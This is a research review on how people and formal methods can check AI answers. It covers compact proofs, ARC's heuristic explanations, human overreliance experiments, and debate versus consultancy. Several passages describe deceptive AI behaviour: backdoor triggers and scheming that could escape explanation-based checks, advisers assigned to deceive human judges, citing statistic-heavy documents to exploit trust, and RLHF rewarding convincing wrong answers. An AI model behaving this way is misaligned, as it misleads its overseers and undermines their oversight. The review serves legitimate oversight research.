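Suppose a model uses two blood measurements to predict whether a drug will help a patient. The agreed type of rule draws a straight line across a chart of the two measurements and predicts that the drug helps everyone on one side. The drug helped three past patients, whose measurements were (1, 1), (5, 1) and (3, 5). A new patient's measurements are (3, 2), inside the triangle formed by the other three. If all three corners are on one side of a line, so is the whole triangle, so every rule of this type that is right about the past patients predicts that the drug will help the new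 one. A doctor can check this with a pencil and a ruler. With d measurements, d + 1 past patients are always enough to justify the prediction this way, if the new patient lies within the region spanned by the patients the drug helped.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule is of the agreed type and the data contain at most b errors. If the drug fails for people in the middle of the range, no straight line describes its effects, and the triangle doesn't justify the prediction. The example above also takes b to be zero. If one record might be wrong, the doctor could use two triangles with no corners in common, each containing the new patient. A straight-line rule that predicts the drug won't help the new patient must be wrong about at least one patient in each triangle. That would require at least two errors in the data, which can contain only one.

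Some predictions have no short explanation of this kind. If exactly one of 100 employees leaked a document, proving who did it by elimination requires alibis for the other 99. If one alibi might be false, the proof requires two for each of them, or 198 in total.

The doctor gains a reason to believe the prediction and three cases to look up, but doesn't learn how the model reached its answer. The method also needs far too much data when there are many measurements. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, the past cases all have the same label and are spread evenly through a ball, and the new case is halfway from the centre to the edge. The new case can't be inside the region the past cases span unless at least one of them is as far out in that direction. About a fifth of past cases are that far out when there are two measurements, but only about one in 26 million when there are 100.

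Flexible rules cause a more basic problem, which is that no set of examples can force the prediction. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so some network will agree with all the training data and still give a different answer for the new case.

### Turning an account of a network into a proof

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what procedure a network follows by studying the numbers it has learned. Researchers can easily come up with a plausible explanation that is only partly true. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test such explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using them to prove how accurate the network is.

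Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers studied how the networks worked and found a simple procedure. A network gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, then copies the number with the most weight. For example, 50 gets about 12 times as much weight as 48.

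To turn this account into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that take a network's parameters (the numbers it has learned) and calculate an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A mathematical argument shows that the program never overstates the accuracy. The proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's calculation, so its length depends mainly on how much arithmetic the program does. The researchers tried 102 strategies and compared the lengths of the proofs with the accuracies they guaranteed. Four of them show the pattern:

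| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only inputs with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs and counts the right answers. Its guarantee is exact, but the proof requires no understanding of how the network works. It also quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs. Adding a fifth number would multiply the work by about 80.

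The next proof uses the fact that the network combines the numbers by a weighted average. For example, suppose the input is 20, 10, 50, 30. If the network gives the right answer whenever the 10 and 20 are replaced by two 10s or two 20s, in any order, it must also give the right answer for the original input. The proof therefore doesn't require testing inputs with four different numbers.

The shortest proofs also use the finding that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. This lets them treat many small numbers as a group and assume the worst case for that group. The methods in the last two rows of the table differ in how they add up two effects that depend on the same number. The cruder method takes the worst case of each effect separately, as if the number could be 3 and 60 at once. This halves the guaranteed accuracy, although the networks are the same.

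A mistaken account of a network cannot produce a false guarantee. If the account is wrong, it differs greatly from the real network, and the program has to lower the guaranteed accuracy to allow for the difference. An explanation in words lacks this safeguard, because a wrong one can sound as good as a right one. But the method works only if someone can formally define a right answer, which is easy when the task is finding the largest of four numbers and much harder when it is giving good medical advice.

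### Why noise makes short proofs weak

A short proof relies on a lossy explanation, which replaces the network's parameters with a simpler pattern. The differences between the pattern and the real parameters look like random noise, and the proof must bound how much harm they could do.

In practice, noise mostly cancels out. If 100 errors of 0.01 are each equally likely to be positive or negative, they usually add up to about 0.1 in size. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four tables of parameters that determine the weights, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

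Errors can also grow as they pass through a network. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies a simplified version of a transformer one block at a time, gives a formula that combines the blocks' errors into an upper limit on the total error. If each of 12 blocks has an error of at most 0.1 and no block amplifies differences in its input, the limit is 1.2. If each block might double those differences, the limit is 409.5, even if the real error is tiny.

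Researchers might be able to change the networks instead of the proofs. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 40), Jason Gross described projects that train networks further to suppress the noise, in the hope that people can then prove things about the networks.

### Later results

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, such as "swap the first two" followed by "reverse the order". Earlier researchers had published different accounts of how such networks do this. A proof based on one of those accounts could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. A proof based on a new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third as long as checking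 every input by brute force.

For about half the networks, proofs based on the new account also guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers examined these networks and found that many did not work as the account described, a gap in their understanding that they might have missed without the failed proofs. But Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. The older account contained true observations about the networks that a more skilful proof might have used better.

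In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained a part of a network that earlier work had treated as a black box. The network adds numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. They found that its neurons act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. This let them calculate an upper limit on the error without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They counted a limit as meaningful if it was smaller than the quantity the neurons were estimating, which is a modest standard.

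People had to write all these proofs by hand for each type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them using a *crosscoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into features across many layers at once. The method works in principle and gives meaningful limits within some individual layers of a small model that writes children's stories. For the whole model, the errors are still so large that the proof guarantees nothing. The part of the error that comes from features affecting one another shows which features cannot be understood separately, and this by-product is the most useful result so far.

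*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measured the errors of explanations for larger language models. Researchers often study such a model by training a second network to imitate part of it, using features that people can label. A safety auditor might read these labels instead of the model's activity. In one example, the most active features for a sentence showed that "culture" referred to growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording that kept the meaning, the most active features suggested workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have approved a dangerous request.

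This effect varies in size between models. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only eight or nine of the 20 most active features unchanged. In a similar imitation of Google's Gemma 2 2B, about 15 of the 20 stayed the same.

These tests can find bad cases but cannot rule out worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculated a limit on how far the imitation could depart from the model across a whole range of internal states near those that a sentence produces. Training the imitation with this limit in mind lowered the limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since it changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of single-synonym replacements. The researchers treated each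 layer separately because nobody can yet run such calculations through a full model.

### Best guesses instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, funded the original work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's main objection, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof must allow for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those that don't matter. Proving that something has no pattern is especially hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no sign of a pattern in the digits.

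ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume there is no pattern until someone points one out. For example, with no known pattern in the digits of π, the best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. That guess has to change if someone finds a pattern, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever people discover later. A heuristic explanation of the networks that pick the largest of four numbers gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a proved lower limit, though, such an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

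To score such explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The total has two parts:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the details of the explanation that are true by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

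ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, that outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the circuit ends in an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if either of its two inputs is TRUE. For random inputs, this happens three-quarters of the time. The explanation takes one bit to state, because the gate could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107 bits.

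The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. This explanation takes one bit for each of the 15 pairs of connections and seven pairs of gates that have to be matched, plus one bit for the final gate. The total is 23 bits, with no remaining surprise. This explanation is also a proof, but other explanations need not be proofs.

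The score gives a principled way to decide whether a longer explanation is worth its extra detail. It also allows for behaviour that has no deeper explanation. For example, if a network has memorized a list of facts, the list itself may be the best explanation.

### Objections to ARC's programme

A model might contain a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave on very rare inputs. If nobody has found the trigger, a heuristic explanation leaves it out, and the resulting estimate is falsely reassuring. ARC hopes to avoid this by searching thoroughly for patterns during training.

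*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether such a search would find the right things. One worry is scheming, in which a model behaves well only to hide different goals. Scheming may not help explain the model's performance on ordinary tasks, so a search for the simplest good explanation could leave it out. The method would have to pick out scheming without also spending effort on countless harmless quirks. ARC said in a 2026 reply that it had "much clearer answers" to most of these questions than in 2025, but that critics might not find them comforting.

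Another critic, in the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, wanted a less ambitious programme that would test the assumptions people make when they analyse models, rather than aim for a universal theory. ARC said this was probably the best critique of its agenda it had read.

ARC has nevertheless kept its goal. Its returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC* and plans to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour. According to PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, ARC wants to monitor a model's training, record the structures that appear, and use them to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Ordinary testing is poor at estimating the probability of rare failures. If a failure happens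 once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The programme now depends on a conjecture that such an estimate, given enough information about the model's structure, can be at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of computation. ARC reports fairly general methods for problems involving averages of random products, but these problems are much simpler than a trained language model.

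Even if the programme succeeds, it may not help an overseer understand the model. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of one of ARC's posts, notes that the explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the model itself, because an algorithm will use them. The overseer would receive an estimate of how likely the model is to fail, which could be very valuable but, unlike a sound certificate, would not be guaranteed to be correct.

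### Translating certificates into words

A less ambitious approach starts with a certificate that a computer has already checked and describes it in ordinary language. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) presents such a system, built at J.P. Morgan. Its certificates show whether financial procedures follow certain rules. For example, a certificate might list the steps that can take a customer from an identity check, through sanctions screening, to an approved account. Auditors have to act on these certificates but often can't read them.

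The system works as follows:

1. A small neural network turns the certificate into a written explanation, copying the names of the steps directly from the certificate.
2. Another network, which sees only the explanation, tries to reconstruct the certificate.
3. An ordinary program compares the reconstruction with the original.

If the explanation mentions a credit check that was not in the certificate, the certificate reconstructed from it should contain one too, and the program will detect the addition. An explanation passes if the reconstruction contains nothing absent from the original certificate. It can pass even if it leaves some things out, so the program separately measures how much of the original the reconstruction contains.

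In a test on 420 certificates, 90.0% of the small system's explanations passed. The pass rate was 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of large language models, in which Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the explanations and reconstructed the certificates. The comparison was uneven because, for many certificates, the small system produced 37 versions and kept the one whose reconstruction preserved the most, while the language models had one attempt each. The small system's best single setting had a pass rate of 61.7%.

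Of the 42 explanations that failed, 33 contained only one incorrect fact. The most common mistake was putting a step in the wrong part of the argument. Since the check needs no human, a bank could withhold any explanation that fails it and show the auditor the original certificate instead.

The check can be wrong in both directions. The reconstructing network failed on 3.6% of reference explanations known to be correct. It can also guess the right certificate from a vague or misleading explanation, a possibility Rodriguez and colleagues admit they can't fully exclude. They call 90.0% a lower limit on the true success rate because of the first kind of error, but the second kind means the true rate could be lower.

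The researchers tested whether the two networks had developed a private code that people couldn't read. Shuffling the words of the explanations reduced the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, which suggests that the reconstructing network was reading the sentences. Swapping the names of two steps instead reduced it to 17.1%. Some of the explanations that still passed after the swap may have been true, because the order of steps doesn't matter in every certificate, but others may have been false and the check missed them.

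The method requires an exact list of facts to compare, which most explanations don't have. The system covers 207 named steps from one area of finance and would need retraining for any other area. It becomes less reliable when a certificate has more than about 15 steps spread over three or more lists. Experts in the field wrote the 48 templates behind the training explanations. The pass rate fell to 82.4% on wordings that were not in the training data.

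These explanations help auditors who couldn't read a certificate understand what it states. But a faithful translation won't reveal a specification gap unless the auditor notices that the computer checked the wrong rule. The people in charge of the procedures said the explanations were clear and useful, but the researchers did not formally test whether the explanations improved readers' decisions.

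## Experiments with people judging AI answers

Several research groups have tested whether the justifications that come with AI answers improve people's decisions. In a typical experiment, a person sees a question, an AI system's answer and a justification for it, then decides whether to accept the answer. The researchers know the right answers and make sure that some of the AI system's answers are wrong, so they can count how often people accept wrong answers, which is called *overreliance*, and how often they reject right ones. A justification that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally hasn't helped people tell them apart.

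### Highlighted words

In several early experiments, people did better with an AI system that explained its advice than on their own, but the system alone did better still. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several such results. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own, close to chance, and 74.6% of the time with the system. The system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its advice. Although explanations seemed to help, such results can't show whether they improved people's judgment or only persuaded people to defer to a more accurate system.

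Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Crowd workers, about 100 in each condition, decided whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that a researcher had written or adapted from a textbook.

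On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

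The researchers tried to prevent this by also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because someone who distrusts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer. Having a person choose the highlights instead of a program didn't help much either. For the beer reviews, 53% of participants rated the human-chosen highlights useful, compared with 38% for the program's, but participants didn't make significantly better decisions with them.

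The book reviews were an exception. When the AI system was wrong about these, people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help. The workers also learned after every review whether they had been right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that they noticed the system's obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less. Overseers can't count on getting feedback that quickly.

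### The maze and the cost of checking

To account for results like these, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, highlighted words may show what led an AI system to call a review positive, but a person still has to read the review to know whether it is.

Their contrasting example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person must either solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the path to the certificates of computer science, but they also point out that a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

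Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI system's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the system together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three showed a gain, but there was also a gain when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. The match between verification and improvement is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

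An experiment that varies how much effort checking takes is better evidence, and one of the five did this. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 340 people mazes with four possible exits and an AI system that picked the right exit 80% of the time. All participants saw the suggested exit, and half also saw the path drawn on the maze. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The drawn path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the two smaller sizes.

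The researchers then gave another 170 people the same paths as lists of words, such as "left, up, right". A list contains the same information as a drawing, but following it across a large maze is tedious. People accepted more wrong exits with the lists than with the drawings, and about as many as people given no explanation did. In another experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent. So the participants could check the answers, and did so more often when checking was easy or when they had more to gain.

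In a final version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but each saw only three wrong exits, so the result covers 45 decisions. The mazes were also an ideal case, because the AI system's path went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. By contrast, a language model can write an explanation of a wrong answer that contains no visible fault.

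### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each and asked which were true. Half were false, and all came from a collection in which people use Wikipedia to write claims that will fool others. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of them. The workers were in five groups of 16, and each group saw something different:

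| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| The passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people scored 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages, and the explanation took them about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations left people less accurate than if they had seen nothing. They would have scored 78% overall by accepting every ChatGPT verdict without reading the explanation or the passages.

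Arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but they made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he was third, and against it by saying that he was fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can see that the two arguments disagree but can't tell which is right.

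People who had both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably read the passages. They were still less accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong than people who had only the passages (43% against 54%). With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, an explanation can mislead people even after they have looked at the evidence.

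Readers who had only an explanation most often caught its mistakes by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch that mistake without knowing anything about Hughes. Such contradictions accounted for 41% of the cases in which readers rejected a wrong explanation, so if a model made as many mistakes but contradicted itself less often, its mistakes would be harder to catch.

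In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading explanations when they can't check anything. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a person gave a higher estimate to a right answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so the explanations left out much of the information about reliability that was available inside the models.

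Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation was typically 115 words, a short one 34, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" nine. Across all the models, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to mean much.

Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still didn't answer the questions more accurately themselves. People who replaced a model's answer with their own were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39% of the time. A warning may be more useful to an overseer who can send doubtful answers to an expert than to one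 who has to correct them personally.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but we can't infer from their lower error rate how often people would notice the remaining mistakes.

### Sources instead of explanations

A link to a source lets the reader check an answer, but only if they follow it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations in an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in an earlier trial, such as whether more than two-thirds of South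 Americans live in Brazil.

The researchers got explanations of wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. The experiment therefore tested deliberately misleading explanations, although the participants didn't know that.

| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
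| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a justification should do. But the best choice depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 74% with an explanation and sources, and about 69% with sources alone. People with sources alone would still have caught a larger share of the wrong answers, but only a tenth of the answers would have been wrong.

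Three of the 12 misleading explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. This agrees with what Si and colleagues found, but in both studies the contradictions were accidental and occurred on only a few questions.

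Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even after opening an accurate source, people got most of these questions wrong.

In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT over video calls. They opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People may behave more carefully when a researcher is watching, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often an overseer would open sources at work.

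### Evidence beside the answer

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. Its 208 participants each checked eight claims with the help of an AI system that was wrong about half of them. The screen that showed the system's verdict also had two documents, which participants could open with a click. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

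This time, about 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation changed either rate significantly, but people who got explanations read less of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

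Kim and colleagues' participants were much worse than Warren and colleagues' at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they had both an explanation and sources, they agreed with 79.9% of Theta's right answers and 76.9% of its wrong ones. Part of the difference is probably that checking two documents on the screen takes less effort than checking three unfamiliar websites. But Kim and colleagues also chose questions on which the wrong answer seemed more plausible, and their participants had to settle on an answer. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to do more research, which is an easier way to reject a verdict. Every group in Warren and colleagues' experiment had the documents, so we can't tell from it how much difference the documents made.

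The study shows that people judge evidence by its appearance when they have no other way to judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants guessed how reliable the documents were from their format and language. Several participants trusted documents that contained statistics, even though they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. An AI system could exploit this habit by citing documents full of figures.

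*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how well people checked an AI system's answers with a complete document, selected passages or a language model's explanation. Those given explanations accepted answers more often and missed more of the errors. They trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the documents or passages, but they had more trust in the AI system that had given the answers. A short extract saves effort only if it contains everything the answer depends on, and people were somewhat less accurate with the passages or the explanation than with the whole document when they checked answers that listed or summarized material.

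People can also check answers superficially. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots in which 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. Some still relied on wrong answers, and some checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

Making people more suspicious isn't enough either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and giving advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in some conditions, but people generally didn't get better at choosing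 when to rely on the AI system. In some conditions they felt more confident after choosing badly. Fok and Weld's theory would predict this result, because none of these methods gave people a new way to check an answer.

The theory doesn't explain every result. Bansal and colleagues' highlights didn't prove what a book review said, yet people who saw them did better when the AI system was wrong. Si and colleagues' participants had ten relevant passages to read, but those who also saw a wrong explanation may still have followed it. To check an answer, a reader has to both read the evidence and recognize which sentence settles the question, and a confident explanation can point to the wrong sentence.

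### How an overseer's work differs

In all these experiments, at least one answer in seven was wrong, and in several, half were. Someone who audits a good AI system might see hundreds of acceptable answers for each bad one, and UK AISI warns that it is difficult to stay attentive when errors are so rare. The experiments could therefore overstate how well people would catch errors at work. They could also understate it, because an employee who knows the subject and is accountable for the result might do better than a crowd worker who earns a few dollars.

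A trial in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) came closer to real work. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Participants reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met a list of requirements. One group had an AI assistant that flagged possible problems. If time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Trials this realistic are hard to run at a large scale. Each group completed 204 reviews, which at 12 per person is the work of only 17 people.

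### Advisers with orders to persuade

In the experiments described so far, the AI system gave its support once and then the person decided. In *consultancy*, the person instead has a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argues for an answer assigned by the researchers. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, and in those cases the adviser has to deceive the person. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate.

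Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. The judges first said whether a claim was true, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and finally judged the claim again. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

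The average for consultancy combines large effects in opposite directions:

| Judge's first answer | Answer the adviser defended | Sessions | Judges who were right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When judges started with the right answer, a deceptive adviser talked them out of it about half the time, even though the judges could question the adviser. Honest advisers had an advantage, changing the minds of three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong. Debate misled people less often. Among judges who accepted the scientific consensus, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

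Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser deceives. With the table's rows combined, judges ended up right 84% of the time with an honest adviser and 37% of the time with a deceptive one. If those rates stayed the same, a single adviser that was honest more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate's 70.1%. The case for debate is therefore strongest when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest, which is the situation its inventors had in mind.

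*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier trials, which had conflicting results. In the first ones, short debates about long texts didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate because, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they agreed more often with stronger advisers. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found that debate didn't consistently beat answering the question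 directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

A plausible explanation for the disagreement is that some claims take more effort to check than others. If a debater misrepresents a hidden text, the opponent can point to the passage that contradicts the claim, and the judge has only that short passage to consider. Without such a text, the opponent may have only another argument to offer.

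Carro and colleagues tested people in this harder situation. In five experiments with 507 participants in all, Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and nobody had a hidden text. In the main debate experiment, each person answered a question, read a debate of three short turns per side, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

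The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and those who read debates happened to start below the 50% that guessing would give. They would have improved on average by dropping their first answers and guessing. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 people in each experiment.

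In another experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing. The result is therefore not firm evidence that the debates taught people something they could apply to other questions.

These trials also left out some protections that theorists have proposed. Barnes and Christiano suggested cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier saved state of the opponent, as a defence against ambiguous language. Michael and colleagues didn't use it. UK AISI notes that human debaters can't fully reproduce it. Its agenda also lists prover-estimator debate as a protocol that still needed a trial with people.

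Carro and colleagues got more accurate judgments by combining people's answers after the debates. When they grouped the answers and gave more weight to confident people, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people talk to one another after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. People judged 61.3% of debates correctly overall, but 75.0% of those in which they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer who acted only on these high-confidence answers would still be wrong a quarter of the time, and would need another way to decide the other 72% of cases.

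## Experiments that train models to be checkable or convincing

In most experiments with human judges, the judges' decisions don't change how the AI system justifies its answers, but in training they do. Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that receive a high reward. If the reward is an overseer's approval, the model can gain more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

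Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and an overseer approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overseer then approves 65% of all answers. If training makes 60% of the answers right, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if the model's accuracy stays the same but the overseer approves half of the wrong answers. Both changes earn the same reward, so the result depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

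### Models trained on human approval

Having people rate every output would take too long, so in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate only a sample. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

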